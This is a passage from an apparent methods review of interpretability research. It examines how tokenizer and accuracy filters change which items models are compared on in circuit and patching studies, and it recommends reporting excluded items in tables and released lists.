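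Overlap can mislead in the other direction too. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) found circuits for six tasks in models from three families. With the method that Tigges and colleagues used, circuits for two different tasks in the same model had an average overlap of 0.56. Disabling a task's own circuit lowered its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than disabling another task's circuit. Shared components may therefore just be ones the model needs for almost everything. The indirect object result is less vulnerable to this objection because Tigges and colleagues also tested what the heads do.

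Circuit size is no more reliable as a measure. Tigges and colleagues report that larger models have larger circuits, but percentages from Makou and colleagues work out to about 3,500 connections for Pythia-410M and only 900 for Pythia-1B. Pythia-1B has more parameters but only a third as many attention heads, so it has far fewer possible connections. The two studies count different things, and Makou and colleagues used different removal thresholds for these two models. Even so, circuit size seems to depend on how a developer divides a model into heads as well as on model size.

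Frequency did have one clear effect. Using the logit lens, Makou and colleagues found that the models reached their final prediction later for rare words. In Pythia-1.4B, the difference was about 29% of the network's depth, or seven of its 24 layers. If one model's tokenizer leaves it with more common test words than another model's, it could appear to finish the task several layers earlier even if both models use the same algorithm.

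Pythia seems to use the same computation for frequent and rare tokens in this test, so a single-token requirement that removed rare words would not have hidden a second mechanism. But the experiment excluded word fragments, and even its rare words were single tokens, so the result doesn't show how Pythia copies a word that its tokenizer splits. A follow-up could use sequences in which every word has two tokens. The prompts would still line up, and the circuits could be compared with those for single-token words in the same model.

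## Testing every model on the same items

Models from different families rarely share a tokenizer, but researchers can test them on the same items by keeping only those that pass every model's filters. This shared item set removes the composition effect, but it excludes every item that fails for even one model. The excluded items can be a small fraction of the candidates or nearly all of them.

### Fixing the list before loading a model

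*Where a Model Sends Its Own Repeated Token* uses an unusual task, but its way of building a shared set of items would suit many other studies. The paper gives a model the same token twice in a row and records the token it ranks most likely to come next. Sometimes that is the same token again. If it is a different token, it is called the repeated token's "destination", which the paper uses to tell model families apart.

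The 4,090 candidate strings are the 2,000 most frequent words in 2,000 documents from the Pile, each with and without a leading space, plus printable characters and whitespace. The author fixed this list before loading any model, so the strings could not have been chosen for giving good results. The shared set contains the strings that are exactly one token for every model.

| Models compared | Strings in the shared set | Share of the 4,090 |
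|---|---|---|
| 12 models trained on the Pile | 3,471 | 85% |
| 19 models with seven groups of tokenizers | 3,355 | 82% |
| The 12 models plus one with a non-Latin vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens | 152 | 4% |

Going from 12 models to 19 added families such as Llama, Gemma and Qwen but removed only 116 strings, because the candidates were mostly common English words, which nearly every tokenizer built on English text keeps whole. Including the model with the non-Latin vocabulary removed more than 95% of the set for every model. The remaining 152 strings are probably mostly single letters, digits and punctuation marks, so we would learn little about words by comparing models on them.

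The list has to consist of strings because token number 1,000 in one vocabulary has no connection to token number 1,000 in another. Within a single model, however, two different entries can look identical when printed, and only their numbers distinguish them. The paper therefore uses numbers within a model and strings across models.

Even when models are tested on a shared list of items, their possible outputs can differ. Suppose two models would both continue a prompt with " Zealand", which is one token for the first model and two for the second. If a researcher compares only the next token, the first model's answer is " Zealand" and the second's is " Ze", which counts as a disagreement. This may partly explain why models with the same tokenizer agreed more often in the study. Belonging to the same family raised agreement more than sharing a tokenizer did (by 0.20 compared with 0.12), though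 the two are still partly confounded, according to the paper.

### Figures from different sets

The same paper warns against comparing figures from different sets of strings. It reports that rounding a model's weights to 8 bits left 90% of destinations unchanged, while two versions of Pythia-410M, one trained on the Pile and one on the Pile without duplicate documents, agreed on only 64%. Both figures come from the same 3,355 strings, so the reader can conclude that rounding matters less than the change in training data. If the first figure had come from common words and the second from rare ones, the gap might have come from the difference in words.

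One remedy that the paper mentions but doesn't test is to build a separate set of shared items for each pair of models. A model with an unusual vocabulary would then reduce the number of items only in its own comparisons. But the results for different pairs would come from different items, which is the problem described in the warning. Suppose A and B both average 0.7 on the items they share, and B and C both average 0.5 on theirs. These comparisons suggest that all three models are alike, but on the items that A and C share, A could still average 0.6 and C 0.4.

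The paper suggests normalizing each pair's result, but that works only if the correction captures how the sets differ. It is safer to use pairwise sets as a check. If the comparison between models A and B comes out differently on the larger set those two share than on the set shared by all the models, the choice of items is affecting the result.

The other untried remedy is "byte-level anchors", which presumably means matching places in the text by counting bytes, the units in which computers store characters. Every tokenizer has to cover the same bytes, so the end of "Siobhan" is the same place for every model, however many tokens come before it.

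### How a second filter can undo the first

A shared set of items can become uninformative if researchers filter it again by how the models behave. Two versions of Pythia-410M, trained on different data, agreed on 63.6% of destinations. Two runs of one model at different levels of numerical precision agreed on 71.3%. The change in training data therefore had an effect beyond rounding noise, though not a large one.

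The author then kept only strings whose top token led the runner-up by a set margin, a reasonable filter because near-ties can flip for trivial reasons. Agreement rose to 99.81% between the two versions and 99.83% between the two precisions. The effect of the training data disappeared, because the strings on which a model was least certain were also the ones that distinguished the models.

An accuracy filter may do the same thing in a circuit study. If two models differ mainly on items near the limit of their ability, keeping only the items that both answer correctly will make them look more alike than they are.

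Items on which nothing could have changed can also mislead, by making a model look more stable than it is. In Pythia-410M, only 8 of the 3,471 strings were tokens that lead to themselves, and rounding the model's weights to 4 bits changed this for all 8. Counted over the full set, that is a change in only 8 of 3,471 strings, which looks like near-perfect stability.

### Samples written as text

Shared items don't have to be single tokens. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* studies attention heads that copy information from much earlier in a long text. Each sample is a passage from an old book with a sentence inserted that gives a secret passphrase of five random characters, followed by a question asking for the passphrase. An answer is correct if the generated text contains the exact passphrase, so it doesn't matter how many tokens the model needs to write it.

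The author first specified each sample as text, with a passage, a hidden sentence and a position for that sentence. A sample was kept only if its length in tokens was valid for all four models in the main comparison. The author acknowledges that this rule reduces the number of shared samples but doesn't say by how much. The tokenizer that needs the most tokens for a given passage sets the limit for all four models, so passages with unusual words or spellings were probably the most likely to be excluded.

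The models then receive the same text, but the number of tokens between two points in it can differ from model to model. A sentence 1,000 words back might be 1,300 tokens away for one model and 1,500 for another. This matters because the study is about rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which encode how far apart two tokens are. Researchers can match the text or the distance in tokens, but usually not both.

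Matching the items also doesn't make effect sizes comparable. The author disabled the part of the position signal that changes slowly with distance, which reduced recall in all five models tested this way. In Mistral-7B, the effect was 0.5 percentage points when the intervention covered 31% of the retrieval heads and 69 points when it covered all of them. Thirty heads make up a larger share of the retrieval heads in some models than in others, so intervening on 30 in every model would have tested some models much more strongly. The paper compares the direction of the effect across models, but not its size.

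### Can random sampling replace a common list?

Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, argues that models don't need a common list. The study measures how many instructions a model can follow at once. A prompt contains rules such as "lake -> stone" and a text of random nouns, and the model has to rewrite the text with every rule applied. Its instruction capacity is the number of rules at which it still makes a given share of the replacements correctly. GPT-4o mini's capacity at 95% was about 37 or 38 rules.

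Every word in these rules has to be one token, so that a model can't replace half a word. Kutomanov started with 3,581 one-syllable singular nouns and kept the 2,220 that are single tokens for GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Qwen2.5. These three tokenizers removed 38% of the candidates, while seven groups of tokenizers removed only 18% in the repeated-token study, probably because Kutomanov's nouns came from a pronouncing dictionary, which contains many rare words.

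Kutomanov recommends building a new list by the same rules for a model with another tokenizer. The models would then be tested on different words, but each measurement averages over many random selections, which is supposed to make the results comparable.

Random selection evens out differences between words on the same list, but not differences between lists. Suppose that, with a certain number of rules, two identical models replace common words correctly 97% of the time and rare words 91% of the time. If one model's list has 80% common words and the other's has 50%, their averages are 95.8% and 94.0%. More random selections would only make these averages more precise. The first model would pass the 95% standard at this load and the second would fail it, so their measured capacities would differ.

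Kutomanov's statistical model has the same limitation. In simplified form, it is:

log-odds of a correct replacement = effects of the load + b

where b is the difficulty of the particular words in one request and averages zero over all requests. If every request from the second list is a little harder, b can't represent that, because its average would no longer be zero. The fit would instead lower the model's baseline, and the harder list would look like a weaker model.

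Other passages in the paper support using a common list. Kutomanov writes that the vocabulary helps define how much load one rule represents, that using the same words for all models makes their data comparable, and that different models can receive identical tasks.

The best defense of separate lists is that the choice of words may hardly matter, because the task requires no understanding of the text and all the words are short nouns. If a model replaces "lake" as reliably as any other word on the list, any list would work. But the study measured only GPT-4o mini on a single list, so it doesn't test this. A researcher could build a second list from nouns that GPT-4o mini's tokenizer keeps whole and Qwen2.5's splits, then measure GPT-4o mini on both. Equal capacities would support Kutomanov's argument.

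Until someone tests the models on the same words, separate lists can show how many rules each model handles with words it reads as single tokens, but not whether one model handles more rules than another. Nayeem and Rafiei took this precaution when they repeated their analysis on the 47 name pairs that all eight models could use.

### Answers that are one token by design

Researchers can avoid filtering answers by choosing a format in which every answer is one token. Mueller and colleagues do this in two tasks in their benchmark, where the model must answer with a letter from A to D. In one task, the model must identify an object's color after reading it in the prompt. The other consists of school science questions. To corrupt a prompt, they move the right answer to another place in the list or change the letters that label the answers, for example from A, B, C and D to E, Z, F and L.

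This meets the single-token requirement but does not fully meet the equal-length one. For the color questions, the researchers could also replace the object or its color. They did not make such changes to the science questions because those prompts vary too much to share a template at the token level.

The format also demands an ability that some models lack. The table shows how often each model's top token was the right letter.

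| Model | Color, A–D | Color, random letters | Easy science, A–D | Easy science, random letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 92% | 90% | 93% | 86% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 100% | 70% | 79% | 57% |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 100% | 52% | 73% | 26% |
| GPT-2 small | 6% | 0% | 3% | 0% |

GPT-2 small fails the multiple-choice task almost completely, and Mueller and colleagues report no circuits for it on that task. This leaves the best-studied model out of the comparison, even though no tokenizer removes any of the task's items.

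The accuracy filter can also leave the other three models with different items. Qwen answers every color question correctly with the usual letters but only about half of them with random letters. If a study kept only the questions that all three models answered correctly in both versions, between 2 and 26 of the 50 questions in the public test set would remain, depending on how much the models' errors overlap.

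Asking for a letter also changes what the model has to do. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) describes multiple-choice answering as two stages, deciding and binding. Binding presumably means connecting the chosen option to its letter. Mueller and colleagues tested a similar idea, that a model first works out the answer's position in the list and then looks up the letter there. On the easy science questions, they replaced the signal for the answer's position with one from another prompt. At the best layer, the output changed as predicted in up to 88% of cases for Gemma and 84% for Llama.

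A multiple-choice prompt requires the model to look up the letter of its answer, while a prompt such as "The capital of France is" does not. If patching finds the same kind of component in two models near the end of a multiple-choice prompt, that component may be the one that fetches the letter, and the models could still recall the fact in different ways. Multiple-choice prompts are therefore suitable for testing whether two capable models choose between listed options in the same way, but they give much weaker evidence about how the models recall an answer or write it out.

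### Scoring the whole answer

Another option is to keep the longer answers and change the measure. *Inside VLM Chart Reading* (2026) does this for numbers in a study of how models that take both images and text read values from bar charts. It scores every token of an answer while supplying the answer's earlier tokens, a technique called teacher forcing:

score of an answer = sum over its tokens of log P(token | prompt and earlier answer tokens)

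margin = score of the original answer − score of the altered answer

The study then calculates the usual patching effect, using the margin instead of the logit difference. If both answers are one token long, the margin equals the logit difference, because the term that converts logits into probabilities is the same for both answers and cancels. A researcher can therefore use the same measure for "Mary" and "Priya".

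The measure also removes part of the bias against split words. Suppose a model's score for "Priya" is always 2 points too low because the tokenizer splits the name. The margins in the clean, corrupted and patched runs all contain that same error, so it cancels when the formula subtracts one margin from another. An error that varies with the prompt would not cancel, and Lesci and colleagues did find that being a single token makes a word's probability more stable across contexts.

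The difficulty for patching is that a model computes a longer answer in several places. For the sum 347 + 231, the answers 578 and 573 have the same first two digits. In a model that writes digit by digit, the scores of those digits cancel, and the margin is simply:

log P(8 | prompt, 5, 7) − log P(3 | prompt, 5, 7)

This avoids the logit difference at the equals sign, which is always zero for such a pair. But the model predicts 8 or 3 only after processing the 7, two positions after the equals sign. A patch at the equals sign would therefore still test different steps in this model and in Llama 3, even with the same items and the same measure.

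Patching the answer's own positions would capture the later steps, but the researcher would then need a separate run for each of the two answers, because the activations there depend on which answer the researcher supplied. Scoring whole answers also doesn't relax the requirement that the prompts in a pair have equal lengths, and position-aware methods don't remove it.

*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) distinguishes two ways of patching when answers have several tokens. Joint-token patching measures a component's effect on the probabilities of the whole sequence, so it can show whether the component matters for producing "Priya" at all. Next-token patching measures the effect on one prediction at a time, so it can show whether the component helps to choose "Pri" or only to add "ya", which the model may complete almost automatically. A comparison of mechanisms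 needs both, because components in two models can have the same total effect but act at different tokens.

### Models that differ only in their tokenizer

All these designs compare existing models, which differ in training data and architecture as well as tokenizers. For *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026) trained 14 models that are as similar as possible except for the tokenizer. Each has about a billion parameters, not counting the vectors that represent its tokens. The tokenizers include those of GPT-2, Llama 3.2, Gemma 2, Qwen 3, Aya and ByT5. ByT5's tokenizer works with individual bytes and has a vocabulary of only 259.

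The researchers merged all 14 vocabularies into one to give the models the same starting point. If " Mary" is a token in several models' vocabularies, its vector starts with the same values in each of those models.

Each model trained on about 100 billion tokens, but the amount of text differed because a token covers more text in some vocabularies than in others. The model with ByT5's tokenizer trained on about 100 gigabytes of text, and the one with Gemma 2's trained on 471. Training every model on the same text would have required different numbers of training steps, which the researchers considered worse. As a check, they trained four models on equal amounts of text. This changed accuracy on ordinary questions, but the models' robustness to altered text did not depend on the amount.

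They measured robustness with simple multiple-choice completions, such as the capital of France, and versions of the same questions with typos, missing accents or unusual formatting. To compare answers across tokenizers, they divided each answer's log-probability by its length in bytes, which is the same for every model. They chose questions that most of the models could answer, so that a drop in accuracy would reflect the altered text. The score was the drop as a share of the original accuracy.

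The drop, averaged over the types of alteration, ranged from 17% for TokenMonster, an English-only tokenizer with 32,000 tokens, to 27% for Tekken, a tokenizer from Mistral. It was nearly the same for the tokenizers of the model families that appear most often in circuit studies, at 25% for GPT-2 and 26% for Llama 3.2, Gemma 2 and Qwen 3. But models can behave similarly without using similar mechanisms, and Altıntaş and colleagues did not look for circuits.

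Their models would suit this search well. Aya's tokenizer keeps whole many names that Llama's splits. In ordinary models, a difference in how the two families process such a name could come from anything in their training. With these models, a researcher could run the indirect object task on the same name in both and attribute any difference to the tokenizer with much more confidence. Names that both tokenizers keep whole would serve as a control. Because the models started from the same values, individual heads might correspond more closely than they do between unrelated models, though different tokens could have made them diverge early in training.

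The experiment would work only if models of this size, trained on five languages, can do the task well enough. It could not show which property of a tokenizer matters, because the Aya and Llama tokenizers differ in several properties, including vocabulary size and training text. Altıntaş and colleagues list this as a limitation of using existing tokenizers. Separating those properties would require building tokenizers from scratch and changing one property at a time.

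## What papers report about removed items

Readers can check a comparison between models only if the paper reports which items were removed for each model and why. Many papers don't even report how each model's tokenizer splits the words or numbers in the task.

### A survey of 120 papers

Baeumel and colleagues measured how common this omission is in research on numeric reasoning. They searched the 2024 and 2025 proceedings of four language-processing conferences (ACL, EMNLP, NAACL and EACL) for titles containing "math", "numer", "number" or "arithmetic", and kept 120 papers after dropping those that were off topic or borderline. They searched each paper for "token", read every occurrence, and recorded whether it mentioned that some models write numbers digit by digit and others in larger pieces.

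| What the paper does | Papers |
|---|---|
| Mentions how its models tokenize numbers | 11 |
| Compares models across the two schemes without mentioning it | 83 |
| Uses models with only one scheme, without mentioning it | 20 |
| Includes a model whose tokenizer is not public, so its category is unclear | 6 |

Of the 11 papers that mention tokenization, four use a single scheme and describe this as deliberate, two train their own models, and two mention it only as background. The other three compare models with different schemes and discuss the consequences. They are the only ones to do so among at least 86 papers that compared models across the two schemes.

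The survey's search missed number-related papers whose titles use other words, and its authors did the sorting themselves. They classified each tokenizer by the largest whole number it stores as one token, which can hide gaps among smaller numbers. For example, they list GPT-2 as a model with multi-digit tokens, while Rai and colleagues write that its tokenizer splits most two- and three-digit numbers. Both statements could be true, but a researcher who needs single-token answers would have to check the specific numbers. The survey also doesn't show that tokenization changed any paper's conclusions. Baeumel and colleagues say the effect could be anywhere from negligible to decisive, and that readers can't tell which from the papers.

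They make three recommendations, based partly on their experiment with separate input and output tokenization:

- Report how a model tokenizes the relevant outputs, alongside its architecture, size and training data.
- Where possible, compare models separately within each tokenization scheme.
- Limit claims about a model's internal mechanisms to the scheme it learned with.

The survey covers numeric reasoning in general, including benchmarks and training methods, and only a few of the papers it reviews are about interpretability. It also doesn't count removed items. If papers followed the first recommendation, readers could work out which items fail the single-token requirement, but not which ones the accuracy filter removes.

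### Audits of interpretability papers

There seems to be no similar survey of how interpretability papers report removed items, although researchers have audited other aspects of their reporting. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, checked whether ten papers they chose state the assumptions behind their causal claims, such as that patching doesn't switch on a dormant parallel circuit. None had a section on such assumptions. Six discussed them partly, including Wang and colleagues' study of the indirect object task, and four did not discuss them explicitly.

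Two other people then rated 30 papers and again found no such section. They worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, so this result is weak evidence about the full texts. They agreed on only 57% of the papers when judging how well the authors disclosed their assumptions, partly because it was unclear whether informal remarks about limitations should count. An audit of removed items should be more reliable, since raters would only have to check whether a paper gives the number of candidates.

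In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that interpretability papers often describe a correlation as if it showed a causal effect. They also point out that an intervention such as activation patching supports a claim about an effect over a particular set of prompts. If a paper doesn't identify that set, readers can't tell exactly what it claims.

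A larger audit need not take much human work. *Position* (2026), a separate paper on explainability research, used a language model to record what conference papers claim to do, such as testing explanations on real users. The same method could be used to collect candidate counts and reasons for exclusion, but it would miss filtering that appears only in a paper's code.

The studies covered so far suggest that such an audit would find that reporting varies. Kutomanov and the study of repeated tokens give both the number of candidate items and the number kept, while Wang and colleagues, Mueller and colleagues, and Garg and Beck don't say how many they removed.

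### Examples of good accounting

Li, Ma and Wang (2026) give an unusually complete account of their samples in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, which studies whether a model's activations help to detect its mistakes. In one task, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B had to name entries in cybersecurity catalogs from their descriptions. A response was usable only if it contained a catalog identifier that the model hadn't copied from the prompt.

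| | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Responses at the start | 9,264 | 9,264 |
| Only copied identifiers from the prompt | 477 | 376 |
| Contained no identifier | 122 | 78 |
| Contained only another type of identifier | 1 | 0 |
| Usable responses | 8,664 | 8,810 |
| Usable for both models | 8,450 | 8,450 |

A reader can calculate from these figures that Llama's analysis includes 360 responses with no usable counterpart from Qwen, and that Qwen's includes 214 with none from Llama. In a second, multiple-choice task, 1,737 of the 1,760 questions were usable for both models.

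Li and colleagues didn't repeat their analysis on the shared items. Adding activations improved error detection in the catalog task by 0.0016 for Qwen and 0.0040 for Llama, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The 360 extra responses are only 4% of Llama's total, but Llama made errors in only 339 responses, and the score depends on how well a method separates those from the rest. If the extra responses include many of those errors, removing them could change the result noticeably.

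Rai and colleagues show which comparisons are missing. Their tables have a dash wherever they didn't run a test, and they explain why they excluded one of their 137 pairs of task versions. In that pair, one circuit's score varied by about 122 percentage points when they resampled the test prompts, so they could not have detected even a very large drop. Their score divides by the difference between the full model and one with every component disabled, which was almost zero for this pair.

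The researchers are less clear about their accuracy filter. They tested models only on tasks where accuracy was "reasonable", but gave no threshold. They kept Qwen in the sequence task even though it scored 52.4% on one version, but excluded GPT-2 from a task about which object is in which box, where its best score was 54.6%. They probably excluded GPT-2 because it did much worse on most other versions of that task.

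Tokenizer statistics are useful even when a study removes nothing. Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025), in *From Tokens to Thoughts*, compared how people and more than 40 language models group 1,049 everyday items, such as "robin" and "chair". They report the average number of tokens per item for each model family:

| Family | Tokens per item | Vocabulary size |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 1.65 | 256,000 |
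| Llama | 2.19 | 128,000 |
| Qwen | 2.19 | 151,600 |
| GPT | 2.30 | 50,000 |
| Mistral | 2.35 | 32,000 |

They also found that token counts did not correlate with their results, which is a useful check. The averages are less helpful for someone who plans to reuse the items in a patching experiment, because they don't show how many items are single tokens. Every split item adds at least one extra token, so an average of 1.65 for Gemma means that at most 65% of the items split and at least 35% are single tokens. For Llama, the average is 2.19, so there may be no single-token items. Listing the number of items with one, two, and three or more tokens would have shown this directly and taken little more space.

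Another option is to repeat the analysis without the filters. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tests whether explanations of a model's behaviour correctly predict what it would do if the prompt changed. Its filters kept 1,294 of 4,433 claims for Gemma-3-27B, 1,497 of 4,041 for Qwen3-8B and 1,076 of 3,972 for Qwen3.5-397B. With all the claims restored, tools that read activations still did no better than reading the conversation. But models trained to make these predictions, which had matched a reference model on the filtered claims, slightly exceeded it on the full set.

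Lifting those filters works because they removed claims that were vague or hard to test, not claims the method couldn't process. Researchers could lift an accuracy filter in the same way if they reported logit differences before and after patching. They can't lift the single-token requirement without changing how they score answers.

### An exclusion table

Other fields have simple formats for reporting removed items. Reports of medical trials often include a flow chart of how many patients left at each stage and why. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) gives the same kind of information for 251 studies in a table, with one column for each of the two collections they came from. It shows that 84 of 100 studies remained from one collection and 96 of 151 from the other, where missing data caused most of the losses. *Conformal Orbit-Valid Trust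 Horizons for Equivariant World Models* (2026), a paper about AI models that predict how an environment will change, adds a column for whether each filter depends on the outcome.

The table below combines these ideas in an example patching experiment on two models. All its numbers are invented. The first four rows give the number of prompt pairs left, with the number removed at that step in brackets.

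| Step | Uses the model's answers? | Model A | Model B | Left for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting pool | – | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Single-token requirement | No | 700 (−300) | 850 (−150) | 640 |
| Equal-length requirement | No | 600 (−100) | 800 (−50) | 550 |
| Accuracy filter | Yes | 400 (−200) | 500 (−300) | 300 |
| Average patching effect, own surviving items | – | 0.62 | 0.48 | – |
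| Average patching effect, shared item set | – | 0.56 | 0.54 | – |

The models differ by 0.14 on their own items but by only 0.02 on the shared set, so the other 0.12 is a composition effect. Readers can also calculate that the effect averages 0.80 on the 100 items kept only for A and 0.39 on the 200 kept only for B, so the filters left the two models with very different extra items. The last column shows that the two tokenizers removed 450 pairs from the shared pool, while the accuracy filter removed 250. Since the table gives the share of the pool that survived, readers could work out worst-case bounds for an outcome with fixed limits.

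"No" in the second column means only that the filter didn't use the model's answers. Such a filter can still favor a particular outcome. A tokenizer filter runs before any patching, but it favors large effects if the effect happens to be larger for common words. The paper on environment models argues that its filters can't favor a particular outcome because they run before anyone measures it, but the 25 records it excluded include failed training runs, and whether a run fails could be related to the outcome.

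### Why the order of filters matters

The order of the filters usually doesn't change which items remain, but it does change how many each filter appears to remove, because an item that would fail two filters is counted only under the first one applied.

In Rai and colleagues' arithmetic task, the effects of low accuracy and tokenization are difficult to separate. They said they tested only Llama because the other models answered too few questions correctly and had tokenizers that split the numbers. The splitting may partly explain the low accuracy, because the target in those models was only a fragment of the answer. Qwen2.5-7B scored 28.6% on sums of two numbers, while Mueller and colleagues measured 37% for a Qwen model about one-fourteenth the size when they checked every digit. The questions differed, and Qwen2.5-7B reached 85% when Rai and colleagues phrased the sums another way, so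 the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, listing all of Qwen's removed items under accuracy would be misleading.

A better method is to test every item against every filter and record each result. The table can then include the number of items that fail only one filter, which doesn't depend on the order of the filters. For items with longer answers, this requires measuring accuracy on the whole answer rather than its first token.

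The order of the steps can also change which items survive if one step is random sampling. Ortu and colleagues drew a separate sample of 10,000 facts for each model. Suppose 2,000 items pass every filter for both models, and a researcher separately draws 1,000 of them for each model. The two samples will share only about 500 items. If the researcher instead finds the shared set first and samples from it once, both models get the same 1,000 items.

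### Releasing the list of items

Counts alone don't show how much two item sets overlap. In the invented example, A keeps 400 of the 1,000 pairs and B keeps 500, so they could share anywhere from 0 to 400 pairs. With a list of item identifiers for each model, researchers can find the exact overlap and recompute it after adding a third model.

The list should include the removed items, with their original text, the result of each filter for each model and the measured effect, if there is one. Ortu and colleagues released only the facts that passed the filters, so other researchers could see that the two models' sets differed but not which filter had caused the difference.

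Identifiers also help when a dataset changes. "CounterFact", for example, may refer to any of several adapted versions, and item 500 may differ between them. Including each item's text avoids this problem.

### Checklists and standards

Existing checklists don't clearly cover any of this. Trott's paper includes the checklist of NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, which includes a question about whether the paper gives enough information to reproduce its results. Trott answers yes because the paper names the models and data and describes the analyses. A researcher could give the same answer without reporting how many candidates each tokenizer removed.

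*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) proposes a checklist that would be easier to adapt. It includes a question about whether a paper's main claims depend on the behaviour of existing models generalizing, where behaviour includes activations and other mechanisms. Authors who claim a replication would generally have to answer yes, and a follow-up question could then cover which items were removed for each model.

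Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) propose in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* that researchers develop shared guidelines on a public platform and revise them as they learn what works. One precedent is MIAME, a standard that lists the minimum information biologists should report about experiments measuring gene activity. Lan and colleagues want interpretability guidelines to be similarly minimal, and warn that passing a checklist can give a false sense of rigor. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) still listed established reporting practices among the field's needs.

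### Costs and benefits

Counting the items that fail a tokenizer filter takes almost no extra work, because the code already makes each decision and only has to save the reason when it removes an item. But evaluation reports often omit details that would take only a few words to include. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) examined 50,461 reported results from AI evaluations and found that 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce them, usually the limit on output length or the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are.

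Researchers may worry that reporting exclusions will make their work look worse. A paper that reports removing 60% of its items seems weaker than one that gives only the final number of items, even if both removed the same share. A conference could eliminate this disadvantage by asking all authors to report how many items they excluded.

The percentage of items removed can mislead because it depends on the starting pool. A researcher who starts with common English names will lose few of them, while one who starts with every name in a voter register will lose nearly all. Someone who thinks of "Mary" and "John" and checks that they work has no meaningful pool to report. Authors should describe how they chose the candidates, and readers shouldn't treat a low percentage as evidence that the items represent the task.

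Repeating the analysis on the shared set can take more work. If the result is an average patching effect and the researcher saved the effect for each item, they only need to recompute the average. If the result is a circuit, the researcher has to repeat the circuit search for every model, and again if adding another model shrinks the shared set.

For a study of one model, one sentence giving the number of candidate items, the filters and the number of items left is probably enough. A claim that a result replicates across model families justifies the full table, because a composition effect can be as large as the reported difference. When repeating a circuit search takes too much compute, researchers can still report the size of the shared set, as Li and colleagues did, and release the item list so that others can run the comparison.
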